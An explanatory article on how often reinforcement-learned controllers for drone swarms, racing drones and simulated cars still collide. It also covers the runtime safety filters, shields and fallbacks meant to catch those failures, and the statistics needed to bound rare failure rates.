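# Residual failures of learned controllers for groups of robots, and the runtime safety systems that catch them

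## What is a learned controller for a group of robots, and what counts as a failure?

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns a robot's observations into commands for its motors. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the robots act, usually in simulation, scores the results, and adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Research groups have built such controllers for racing drones, swarms of palm-sized quadrotors (helicopters with four rotors) and small racing cars. They most often have in mind uses in warehouses, search and rescue, and urban air traffic.

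The older approach uses a planner, which computes collision-free paths from a map and a model of the robots, either before the flight or repeatedly during it. The computation grows quickly with the size of the group. A learned controller does its heavy computing during training, and in flight it needs one pass through a network for each command. But in *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement learning gives up formal guarantees in exchange for adaptability. Nobody has proved that the trained network will avoid a crash, and sometimes it fails to. The residual failure rate is the share of runs, robots or operating hours that still end in failure after training.

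### One control step

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes racing up to four 220-gram quadrotors at a time around a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. Each drone gets a new command every 20 milliseconds.

The step begins with measurements from 42 cameras around the hall, which track every drone. For each drone, the controller receives 39 numbers that describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation and the location of the next two gates. Each rival adds six more, three for its position relative to the drone and three for its relative velocity, so with three rivals the input has 57 numbers.

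The first part of the network condenses the rivals' numbers into a summary of fixed size, so the number of rivals and their order don't matter. The summary is combined with the drone's own state and passed through a layer with memory of earlier steps, then through two ordinary layers. The network outputs four numbers: the total thrust, and how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes.

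A simple onboard controller converts those four numbers into motor speeds. The motors have a time constant of 33 milliseconds, so they complete only about 45% of a requested change within one control step. Thrust, gravity, drag and the air that other drones push downwards then determine the next state, the cameras measure it, and the cycle repeats. At the top speed of about 22 metres per second, a drone travels 44 centimetres between commands, almost four times the distance between its motors.

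Chiu and colleagues' drones weigh 47 grams and carry short-range distance sensors to detect obstacles. They receive the position and velocity of their two nearest neighbours by radio, and their network sets the thrust of each rotor directly. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses a network that maps observations directly to rotor thrusts. That network has roughly a thousand parameters and runs 500 times a second on the real drone.

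### What training maximises

The standard mathematical model of such a group is a Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, a reward for each agent at each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the actions of all agents. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, which describes a single robot's problem.

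Each agent's aim is a high expected discounted return. For drone $i$ in a group of $N$, starting from a given situation, it is

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2 r_{i,2}+\dots+\gamma^T r_{i,T}\,\big]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that drone $i$ receives at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible outcomes when drone $i$ follows its policy $\pi_i$ and each of the others follows its own. Geles and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.985. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 47% as much as an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for about 10%.

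A drone's expected return depends on the other drones' policies as well as its own, so its best policy depends on how its neighbours fly. A policy that is excellent among one set of neighbours can be poor among another.

Designers express what they want through the reward. In the racing work, a drone is rewarded for progress towards the next gate and, to a lesser extent, for its rank. It is penalised for rotating fast and for coming within 20 centimetres of a rival. A crash brings a larger penalty and usually ends the flight. Batra and colleagues, whose drones cooperate, penalise distance from the goal, closeness to neighbours and each new collision. Both formulas discourage collisions but don't forbid them, because a collision is just one penalty added to the other penalties and rewards.

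### How training works

All three groups use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the network. During collection, the policy gives a probability distribution over commands and the program draws one at random, so the drones try slightly different things in similar situations. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. The program then compares what followed each command with the critic's estimate, and makes that command more probable in that situation if the outcome was better and less probable if it was worse.

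The word "proximal" refers to a limit on these adjustments. Once a command's probability has shifted by a set fraction, 20% in the settings of Geles and colleagues, the policy earns nothing more in training by shifting it further on the same batch of experience. Without the limit, one unrepresentative batch could ruin a policy that already flies well.

This takes far more practice than real drones could survive. Geles and colleagues simulate 144 races in parallel and collect about 200 million control steps, equivalent to 46 days of continuous flight for a single drone. Training takes around 27 hours on one graphics card if the opponents are already trained. The other drones are invisible and cannot be hit at first, so that the learner can master the track, and they become solid later. The opponents come from league play, in which three quarters are earlier versions of the learner and the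 rest come from a fixed pool of 20 differently trained policies.

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so engineers vary its parameters at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on one exact set of values. In the racing work, thrust, drag and inertia vary by 10% either way and mass by 5%, and commands arrive up to 40 milliseconds late. The trained network then runs on the real drones with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

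### One policy, many robots

Chiu and colleagues train a single network and load an identical copy onto every drone. The copies behave differently only because each receives different observations. A seventh drone can therefore fly without new training, though it may not fly safely.

The arrangement also permits decentralised execution, in which each robot's command depends only on its own observations and no central program coordinates the group. The computing need not happen on the robots. The racing drones are decentralised in this sense, yet one desktop computer runs all their networks and cameras in the hall supply their observations. The drones of Chiu and colleagues do everything on board, on a 168-megahertz chip with 192 kilobytes of memory. Their critic receives an exact map of nearby obstacles during training, but the drones fly without the critic.

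When a drone's network receives data on only the two nearest drones, a third drone does not affect its command, however fast it approaches, until it becomes one of the nearest two.

### Kinds of failure

A run is one trial of the whole group, from the start until the robots reach their goals, collide or run out of time.

- Two robots collide. This takes out at least two at once, and the impact may knock them into others.
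- A robot hits an obstacle, such as a wall, a gate frame, a pillar or the floor.
- A robot loses control. It tumbles or drops, perhaps after a knock, perhaps after flying through the disturbed air beneath another drone.
- The group falls into deadlock: robots block one another and none makes progress, though none collides. Batra and colleagues note that classical collision-avoidance methods occasionally cause this, because they restrict where each robot may move.
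- A robot fails to reach its goal within the time limit. Unless someone looks at the recording, a deadlock will usually appear in the results as a missed deadline.

Studies differ in how they treat collisions. Geles and colleagues usually end a simulated flight at the first contact, but they let it continue after a random tenth of mid-air contacts because real drones sometimes survive a touch. During training, Chiu and colleagues never end a flight because of a collision. Their simulator throws the drones apart, slows them and sets them spinning, but they may recover and still reach their goals. A drone that does so does not count as a success, because their measure requires a flight free of collisions.

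### Three measures of success

Suppose four drones fly ten three-lap races, with 21 gates to pass in each race. Nine races go perfectly. In the tenth, two drones collide after 14 gates and the other two finish.

Per-robot success is the share of robots that reach the goal without collision. Of the 40 individual flights, 38 succeeded, or 95%. Whole-group success is the share of runs in which every robot succeeds, which was nine out of ten, or 90%. Race completion is the fraction of the race a drone flies before any collision, averaged over all flights. The two drones that crashed each completed two thirds of the race, so the average is 98.3%. For the tenth race alone, the three measures would be 50%, zero and 83.3%.

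The figures also move with the timing of a crash and with how the crashes fall across races:

| What goes wrong in the ten races | Per-robot success | Whole-group success | Race completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone hits a gate after passing 14 | 97.5% | 90% | 99.2% |
| Two drones collide after 14 gates | 95% | 90% | 98.3% |
| Two drones collide before the first gate | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Two pairs collide before the first gate, in the same race | 90% | 90% | 90% |
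| Two pairs collide before the first gate, in different races | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Chiu and colleagues report the first two measures and count a drone as arrived when it comes within 10 centimetres of its goal. Geles and colleagues use race completion as their main safety measure. It is the least strict of the three, because a crash near the finish barely lowers it, and a completion of 90% does not mean that nine races in ten were free of collisions. In their supplement, Geles and colleagues mistakenly describe a fraction of gates passed as a share of races completed.

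Batra and colleagues use another measure, collisions per minute per drone. Converting it into a success rate requires knowing how long the runs were and something about how the collisions cluster. Whole-group success is the most useful figure for someone who needs every robot back undamaged.

### Monitors, filters, shields and fallbacks

Because some failures remain, engineers add runtime safety layers, which monitor or change a learned controller's commands while the robots are running. There are four basic kinds.

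A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the current state or command is dangerous. A safety filter changes a continuous command, such as a thrust, as little as possible to meet a safety condition. This condition is often built on a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative wherever the system is safe. A shield uses a model and a safety rule to block or replace unsafe actions when the robot chooses from a finite set, such as "wait" and "move left". A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is no longer reliable.

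Suppose a drone's network commands full thrust towards a neighbour. A monitor would raise an alarm, a filter would reduce the thrust until the approach was slow enough, and a fallback would ignore the network and, for example, brake to a hover. A shield would suit a robot that moves between the squares of a grid, where the shield could block a step into an occupied square. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and that stopping safely does not complete a robot's task.

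Authors use these words loosely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish them in much the same way, although their shield can replace any unsafe command, not only one from a finite set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) instead uses "safety filter" for the whole assembly of a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. That usage fits *The Safety Filter* (2023), a review that found the same modular structure in methods that look quite different.

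"Shield" also has no settled meaning. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines runtime shielding as a kind of safety filter and notes that other communities use the terms differently. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes "model predictive shielding" as switching to a backup policy, which is the same thing as a fallback. Aerospace engineers have their own umbrella term, "run time assurance". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) applies it both to gradual correction of a command and to the simplex architecture, in which a decision rule switches between a complex controller and a trusted backup.

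So you can't tell from the label alone whether a layer slightly adjusts the controller's commands or takes over from it, or even whether the layer runs in flight. Chiu and colleagues use a safety filter only during training, to shape the reward, and their drones fly without one.

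## How often do trained groups still collide?

Neither of the two main drone studies used a runtime safety layer in flight, so their collision figures measure the learned controllers alone.

### Racing drones

Geles and colleagues, from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, ran 18 real races with two to four drones each. In nine of them, one drone had a human pilot, Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. He flew the same model of drone using a first-person video feed. He already knew the track from earlier experiments and practiced for two hours before the recorded races.

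The drones line up on an arc, one metre apart and equally far from the first gate. At the signal they all head for the gate's opening, which is 1.5 metres square. The autonomous drones wait a random 50 to 250 milliseconds before starting, to match human reaction times. In flight they accelerate at up to 7 g.

The table gives average race completion over three laps, or 21 gates. Each race counts as one flight for every drone in it, so the number of races is the number of flights divided by the number of drones per race.

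| Who flies | Races | Completion, autonomous drones | Completion, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone alone | 13 autonomous, 10 human | 100% | 100% |
| Two autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | |
| Three autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | |
| Four autonomous drones | 3 | 90.87% | |
| One autonomous drone and the human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three autonomous drones and the human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

The four autonomous drones passed 90.87% of their gates, but at most 83% of their individual flights succeeded. They made twelve flights of 21 gates each, or 252 gates in total, so they passed 229 and missed 23. One drone can miss at most 21 gates in a flight, so at least two of the twelve flights must have ended in a crash, and the whole group succeeded in at most two of the three races. The 23 missed gates would fit two drones colliding about halfway through a race, with one a gate ahead of the other.

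The races between three autonomous drones and the human pilot, Schaepper, had similar results. In one race, two autonomous drones collided, which let Schaepper finish second. Counted per robot, the autonomous drones again succeeded in at most ten of twelve flights.

The autonomous drone completed every one-on-one race, but Geles and colleagues also report one mid-air contact with the human's drone. The autonomous drone evidently kept flying after the contact, so that race still counts as completed. By the stricter measure of per-robot success, the autonomous drone succeeded in only four races out of five.

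Across all 18 races, at most 39 of the 44 autonomous flights were free of contact. Three four-drone races are far too few to establish a rate, but average completion with four drones was also about 90% in simulation, where four versions of the policy each flew 64 races against copies of themselves.

In a larger simulated test, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each of five training methods, drew 1,000 line-ups of four from this pool, and ran each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. Most crashes in these 64,000 races were collisions with an opponent, and only a small fraction involved gates or walls. The one exception was a method whose network read the rivals' data as a fixed list, and its drones hit gates more often than rivals. The real flights also suggest that most of the risk comes from other drones, because a drone flying alone completed the course 13 times out of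 13.

Schaepper, the human pilot, had far worse results than the network. He missed 49 of 105 gates in the five one-on-one races, so he failed to finish at least three of them. He also failed to finish at least two of the four races against three drones. But he typically crashed in a different way, by taking growing risks to catch up when he was behind, then hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind at the start pushes a pilot into riskier flying. When he flew alone, he finished every time, and his best lap from a flying start took 5.19 seconds, compared with 5.10 for the network.

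The human pilot also had much less information. The network receives the exact direction, distance and velocity of a drone behind it, while a pilot with a forward-facing camera cannot see that drone. Geles and colleagues acknowledge in their June 2026 preprint that vision-based flight would put the network and the pilot under comparable constraints. The races support the claim that the trained drones crash less than an expert who is chasing them, but don't establish that the drones would be safer than a person with the same view of the race.

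### Eight small drones among obstacles

Chiu and colleagues tested more drones at much lower speed and in tighter spaces. Their simulated drones are 9.2 centimetres wide and fly without a map among cylinders as little as 25 centimetres apart. On the straight course, eight drones cross the obstacles in the same direction. On the swap course, they exchange places, so their paths cross among the obstacles.

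The study compares the learned controller, called LEARN, with two classical planners. Ego-Swarm 2 builds a map from depth cameras, and its drones broadcast their planned paths. HDSM builds its map from laser scans and also shares planned paths. The study ran 50 flights with each method on each course.

| Method | Course | Per-robot success | Whole-group success | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
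| LEARN | Straight | 97.5% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Ego-Swarm 2 | Straight | 95.0% | 78% | 0.92 |
| HDSM | Straight | 76.5% | 30% | 0.41 |
| LEARN | Swap | 84.3% | 48% | 0.53 |
| Ego-Swarm 2 | Swap | 86.0% | 44% | 0.86 |
| HDSM | Swap | 73.5% | 34% | 0.13 |

Each course had 50 runs of eight drones, or 400 individual flights. On the straight course, ten of LEARN's flights failed, spread over six runs. On the swap course, about 63 flights failed, spread over 26 runs. Although about five in six drones succeeded on the swap course, all eight arrived undamaged in only 24 of the 50 runs.

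The planners also fail, HDSM often, so replacing the learned controller with a planner would not by itself have removed the collisions. A planner's path is collision-free only if its map is right, the neighbouring drones do what they announced, and it finds a new path in time. Chiu and colleagues suspect that HDSM's synchronous planning, in which the drones compute their paths in step with one another, works poorly in narrow passages. Both planners tended to send the group through the widest gap in single file, while LEARN's drones spread out over several openings.

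The main claim, that LEARN beats both planners by 10%, rests on the straight course, where LEARN brought the whole group through in 44 runs and Ego-Swarm 2 in 39. On the swap course, LEARN's lead shrinks to 24 runs against 22, and Ego-Swarm 2 does slightly better per drone. LEARN flew at about half a metre per second because it was trained on paths of roughly that speed. Ego-Swarm 2 flew almost twice as fast through the same gaps and might have done better at a lower speed. These results suggest that the learned controller roughly matches the stronger planner with much less sensing and computing, and that neither is safe enough to fly unsupervised on the harder course.

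The methods also fail in different ways. Every LEARN drone on the straight course eventually reached its goal, so the failed flights all involved a collision from which the drone recovered, though real drones may not recover so well. In 18% of Ego-Swarm 2's straight runs, the group failed to complete the task, which seems to mean that at least one drone never arrived. A late drone is usually a less serious problem than a broken one, so two methods with similar success rates can differ considerably in how serious their failures are.

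### Collision figures that disagree

Chiu and colleagues report LEARN's straight-course result twice, once in the comparison with the planners and once in a test of slower radio links. The set-up appears to be the same, and both tables give success rates of 97.5% per robot and 88% for the group. However, the rates of collisions between drones and with obstacles are both 0.020 in the comparison, but 0.080 and 0.120 respectively in the radio test.

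The higher pair, 12% and 8%, cannot be shares of drones. If 12% of the drones had hit an obstacle, at most 88% could have flown without a collision, but the figure in the same row is 97.5%. The higher figures may be shares of runs, though the paper doesn't confirm this. The group failed in six of the 50 runs, which is 12%, and four runs in 50 is 8%. If the figures do count runs, all six failed runs would have included a collision with an obstacle, and four of them would also have included one between drones.

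The planners' figures have a similar problem. Ego-Swarm 2 has an obstacle-collision rate of 0.120 on the straight course but a per-robot success rate of 95%. Both figures can be right only if the column counts collisions and some drones collided more than once, or if it too counts something other than drones. The swap results also differ between the two tables, but by less. Per-robot success is 84.3% in one and 86.4% in the other, and whole-group success is 48% and 51%. Differences this small could come from separate sets of runs. The success rates are therefore a safer basis for comparison than the collision rates.

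### Clutter and slow radio

The failure rate depends heavily on how much free space the group has. Chiu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call traversability:

$$\mathcal{T}=\frac{1}{j\,N\,r}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Traversability is the average of the distances $s_i$ that $N$ imaginary rays travel through the environment before meeting an obstacle, divided by the drone's radius $r$ (4.6 centimetres) and by the number of drones $j$. If the average ray travels 1.84 metres, a group of eight has a traversability of 5. With sixteen drones in the same room, it is 2.5, because each drone has half as much space.

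All three methods succeed less often as traversability falls. The planners' success rates generally fall more than LEARN's, although Ego-Swarm 2 keeps a slight lead on the swap course. A failure rate measured in one room is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a more crowded one, even with the same controller and number of drones.

LEARN's drones normally broadcast their position and velocity 50 times a second. When Chiu and colleagues cut this to five times a second, per-robot success was no worse than before, at 97.7% on the straight course and 88.5% on the swap course. This is because the drones fly slowly. At half a metre per second, a drone moves 10 centimetres, about its own width, in the 200 milliseconds between messages. A racing drone at 22 metres per second would move 4.4 metres in that time. Chiu and colleagues warn that a sudden change of speed, such as a bounce off an obstacle,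 could raise the collision risk when messages are infrequent.

### Six drones in the real world

In 2021, Batra and colleagues flew groups of up to eight real drones with policies trained in simulation. Chiu and colleagues later added obstacles and moved all sensing and computing on board. Six drones flew a 10-metre line through six layouts of obstacles, some in a warehouse and some outdoors. Most obstacles were cylinders 61 centimetres across, and in one layout the team grouped them into larger, less regular shapes.

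The paper describes the result as "near zero collision rates" but gives neither the number of flights nor the number of collisions. The evidence for the claim is the paper's own description, a set of composite photographs and two recorded sets of trajectories.

If the team flew each of the six layouts once, that would make 36 individual flights. If the real drones failed 2.5% of the time, as the simulated ones did on the straight course, about one of those flights would fail. "Near zero" would therefore fit both a controller that fails as often as it did in simulation and one that never fails. The flights show that the policy works on real drones with no further training, which is an achievement on a processor this small, but they don't establish its failure rate.

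The real flights also did not include the hardest simulated case, in which eight drones changed places and failed as a group in more than half of the runs. Instead, four drones started at the corners of a square and each changed places with the drone opposite, through gaps of 50, 40 and 30 centimetres. Several drones shared one opening when the gaps were wide but took separate routes when the gaps were narrow. In a harder variant, the drones crossed along the diagonals through gaps of 50 centimetres. Chiu and colleagues write that the drones did this reliably, but again give no count.

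Each drone has four distance sensors with a 45-degree field of view, so it cannot detect obstacles in half of the horizontal circle around it. In the diagonal test, the drones avoided flying towards their blind spots, even when the planned path led that way. This is encouraging, but all the obstacles were stationary. The authors say the policy might not be able to handle fast-moving obstacles, strong wind, or people and other robots that move unpredictably.

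In a separate test, a single drone faced gaps that narrowed from 60 to 20 centimetres. It got through the narrowest, which is about twice its width. Because the drone flew alone, with the part of the network that handles neighbours removed, the test measures obstacle avoidance and not collisions within a group.

### Simulated cars

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower failure rate in simulated road traffic. The team, at Apple, trained a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. It used self-play, in which copies of the policy control all the road users and learn from one another's behaviour. The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users.

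Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Skills such as merging three streams of traffic at a road closure became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres. The policies in the racing study trained on 46 days of flight.

After training, a simulated vehicle drove for an average of 17.5 years, and more than 3 million kilometres, before it had an incident. This implies an average speed of about 20 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for dense city traffic. The twelve flights in the real four-drone races covered about 2.5 kilometres in total, with at least two crashes, so the simulated vehicles travelled more than two million times as far per failure.

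Much of that factor comes from the test conditions. The racing drones are real machines flying at their physical limits, and they are rewarded for speed. For the 3-million-kilometre test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances in the vehicles' motion, let the policy issue commands more often than in training, and set every vehicle to prioritise safety. The vehicles also received the positions and speeds of nearby traffic directly, which removed most of the difficulty of recognising it with cameras.

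For comparison, the paper cites human drivers' rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. These figures come from real streets, with bad weather, tired drivers and worn brakes, whereas the paper states that its own work was done entirely in simulation. The human figures give a sense of scale, but they can't show that the policy drives more safely than people do, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

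Waymax, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, is a more demanding test because the policy does not control the other cars. They follow the recorded drivers' paths, but a simple rule called the Intelligent Driver Model sets their speed. Each scene lasts 8 to 14 seconds. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the trained vehicle drove less than 4,410 kilometres in total and averaged at least one collision every 24 kilometres.

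Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each of the 187 cases and blamed their own policy for only five. They found that another car had made the collision unavoidable in 55.6% of cases, for instance by swerving into the vehicle, and that the scene began with a collision already under way in 41.7%. If they are right, the policy still had one avoidable collision in less than 900 kilometres. The scenes include many merges, turns across traffic and encounters with pedestrians, so ordinary driving should produce fewer. Even so, 900 kilometres is far short of the headline figure of 3 million, which shows how much that figure depends on the other cars being driven by the same cautious policy.

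More training of the same kind may not close this gap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares how planners trained by self-play perform in traffic with other self-play policies and in traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model. After 100 billion training steps, a gap in at-fault collisions remained between the two. The paper describes Gigaflow's training as a good remedy because it mixes drivers with different priorities, from cautious to reckless.

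A smaller team has since tried a similar method, aiming to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two networks on a detailed map of the city. Each has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and was trained on between 57 and 630 years of driving. On Waymax, the better network collided in 2.20% of scenes and the other in 4.32%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow in their table. Replaying the recorded human drivers gives a collision rate of 0.61%, presumably because of errors in the recorded positions, so even a perfect driver might not score zero.

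Sisask and colleagues conclude that their collision and off-road rates are still too high for real-world use. Their result shows that the general method alone doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Because they changed the map, the network and the amount of training at once, we can't tell which of the three Gigaflow's performance depends on.

The vehicle also deadlocked, getting stuck in 17% of the test scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. In one recurring case, it pulled out to pass a car while another was coming the other way. The vehicle and the oncoming car both braked in time, so the run would count as a success if only collisions were measured, but they then stood facing each other and neither gave way.

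Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between two copies of the policy at intersections and roundabouts. The vehicles would have collided in every encounter at constant speed, but none did. In 59% of cases, however, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, contrary to the traffic rules. Hiding the give-way lines from the vehicles changed who yielded in only one encounter. The copies had learned their own convention for avoiding one another, which works in a fleet of identical vehicles but becomes dangerous when the other driver expects the usual rules.

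## What does a measured failure rate say about larger groups and rarer failures?

Chiu and colleagues measured their main success rates with eight drones and 50 runs per course. Someone who wants to fly 24 drones, or who can't accept one crash in 10,000 flights, needs to know how far they can extrapolate from those rates.

### From one robot to the whole group

Suppose each robot fails with probability $p$ in a run, and one robot's failure makes the others' failures neither more nor less likely. The probability that all $n$ robots succeed is then

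$$P_{\text{group}}=(1-p)^n$$

Small failure rates compound across robots and across repeated missions. If each robot fails in 1% of runs, a group of eight succeeds 92% of the time and a group of 100 only 37%. A group that succeeds in 88% of its runs has a 28% chance of completing ten in a row.

Chiu and colleagues also simulated groups of 12, 16 and 24 drones, so we can check the formula against their results. The table compares the whole-group success they observed with the formula's prediction, which is the measured per-robot success raised to the power of the group size.

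| Method and course | Drones | Per-robot success | Whole group, formula | Whole group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN, straight | 8 | 97.5% | 82% | 88% |
| LEARN, straight | 24 | 88.2% | 5% | 16% |
| LEARN, swap | 8 | 84.3% | 26% | 48% |
| LEARN, swap | 24 | 63.5% | 0.002% | 6% |
| Ego-Swarm 2, straight | 8 | 95.0% | 66% | 78% |
| Ego-Swarm 2, swap | 8 | 86.0% | 30% | 44% |
| HDSM, straight | 8 | 76.5% | 12% | 30% |
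| HDSM, swap | 8 | 73.5% | 9% | 34% |

The group did better than the formula predicts in every row. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, since 44 of 50 runs (88%) succeeded and the formula predicts 41. But the gap is in the same direction in every row, and on the swap course it is far too large to be due to chance. The planners' results show the same gap, so it isn't specific to learned controllers.

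The formula is inaccurate because failures are not independent. A collision between two drones puts two failures in one run, so the same number of failures leaves more runs without any. If every failure were part of such a collision, a group of $n$ drones would behave like $n/2$ independent pairs, and the exponent would be halved. On the straight course, this gives 90% for eight drones and 22% for 24. The observed 88% and 16% lie between these figures and the predictions for independent failures, as expected when some drones hit each other and some hit obstacles.

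Failures in pairs cannot explain the result for 24 drones on the swap course, where halving the exponent predicts a whole-group success rate of 0.4% and the observed rate was 6%. The likely reason is that each run has its own random layout of obstacles, and some layouts are much harder than others. A tight layout can make several drones fail in the same run. If half of the layouts caused no failures and each drone failed 31.4% of the time in the other half, per-robot success would be 84.3%, the rate Chiu and colleagues measured with eight drones on the swap course. Whole-group success would be 52%, twice what the formula gives and close to the observed 48%.

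Whether or not the robots fail independently, the share of runs with at least one failure lies between $p$, when all the robots fail together, and $np$, when no two fail in the same run. For eight drones that each fail 2.5% of the time, whole-group success is therefore between 80% and 97.5%. The formula's 82% is near the bottom of that range. When failures cluster in the same runs, the formula underestimates success, provided that $p$ comes from a group of the same size.

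### Each robot is also less safe in a larger group

That proviso matters because an engineer who had tested only eight drones on the straight course would have put 2.5% into the formula and predicted that 24 drones would succeed as a group 54% of the time, when the actual figure was 16%. The individual failure rate had risen from 2.5% to 11.8%, which outweighed the benefit of clustering. Chiu and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the larger groups to collisions, because few drones on the straight course failed to arrive.

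A group of $n$ robots has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that can collide, which is 28 pairs for eight robots, 276 for 24 and 4,950 for 100. If each pair collided independently in one run out of 10,000, a group of eight would have a collision in about 0.3% of runs and a group of 100 in 39%.

On the swap course, the rate of collisions between drones rose from 0.089 with eight drones to 0.281 with 24. The rate grew 3.2-fold while the group tripled, so the growth was slightly faster than linear, although Chiu and colleagues describe it as sublinear. If the rate counts collisions per drone, as the paper states, the number of collisions per run rose about 9.5-fold, close to the 9.9-fold rise in the number of pairs of drones.

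Most pairs of robots in a very large group never come near each other. If the robots spread out so that each keeps the same number of neighbours as the group grows, collisions should increase roughly in proportion to the number of robots, and each robot's risk should stay about the same. The number of pairs is a better guide to the number of collisions when all the robots have to pass through the same space, as on the swap course or at a race gate.

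A low collision rate in a large group can also mean that the robots hardly moved. With 16 drones, LEARN collides more often than Ego-Swarm 2. With 24, Ego-Swarm 2 stalls before computing its first paths, so its collision rate is much lower. Someone comparing methods across group sizes therefore has to consider both collisions and arrivals.

The racing drones' safety declines even faster as the group grows. In simulation, Geles and colleagues raced up to eight copies of the same policy against each other, though it had trained with at most four drones on the track. With league play, race completion fell from about 90% with four drones to 56% with eight. A drone that crashes loses at most its whole race, so at least 44% of the drones must have crashed, or an average of at least 3.5 in each eight-drone race. The number of rivals each drone faced rose 2.3-fold, from three to seven, while the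 lost share of the race rose more than fourfold. Part of that increase may be due to earlier crashes, which leave more gates unpassed, and part to racing in larger groups than the policy had trained in, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A test at one group size may miss a difference that appears at another. Geles and colleagues also trained policies only against their own earlier versions, without the pool of other opponents used in league play. Like the league-play policies, these completed about 90% of the race with four drones, but they did worse than the league-play policies in larger groups. The paper's average crash rate for league play, 23.3%, covers all group sizes from one to eight and is far below the rate for a race of eight.

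Learned swarms on other tasks have the same problem. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that larger swarms explore more but have substantially more collisions between robots, up to 34.57% for one controller. An operator may accept that trade-off with cheap, slow robots but is unlikely to accept it with racing drones.

### What a clean record can show

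Both drone studies include tests without a single recorded crash. How much such a record is worth depends on the number of independent runs behind it. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

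The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the approximation to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases. The exact formula is easy enough to use for smaller numbers.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
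|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The autonomous drone completed five one-on-one races without crashing, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 45% in such races. If the single mid-air contact in those races counts as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 66%. The 13 solo flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 21%.

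Geles and colleagues list nine completed trials for three-drone racing, but these come from only three races. Nine independent trials would give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. However, the drones in a race start together, share a first gate and fly near one another, so their results aren't independent. If two drones avoid colliding with each other, that one event adds two successes to the count. The nine trials are equivalent to somewhere between three and nine independent ones, and three races without a crash can't narrow that range. The safe count is three, which gives an upper bound of 63%. Three is also the correct count for whole-group success, since each race gives one group result.

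This kind of testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 fails, a team needs about 30,000 flights without a failure. At 17 seconds per three-lap race, that takes 142 hours of flying, not counting battery changes. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 flights. After any change to the controller, the team must start again, because the earlier flights tested a different policy.

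Tests of learned controllers are still far from demonstrating the safety of crewed aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the systems that warn pilots of nearby traffic, reports about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours in US general aviation. Demonstrating that rate through test flights alone would take 12 million hours without a collision, or nearly 1,400 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

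When some runs fail, the calculation gives a range instead of a single bound. LEARN's whole group succeeded in 44 of 50 straight-course runs, so the exact binomial method puts its true success rate between 76% and 95%. Ego-Swarm 2 succeeded in 39 of 50, which gives a range of 64% to 88%. The claimed 10% advantage is therefore uncertain. If both methods had a true success rate of 83%, two sets of 50 runs would still differ by at least five successes nearly a quarter of the time.

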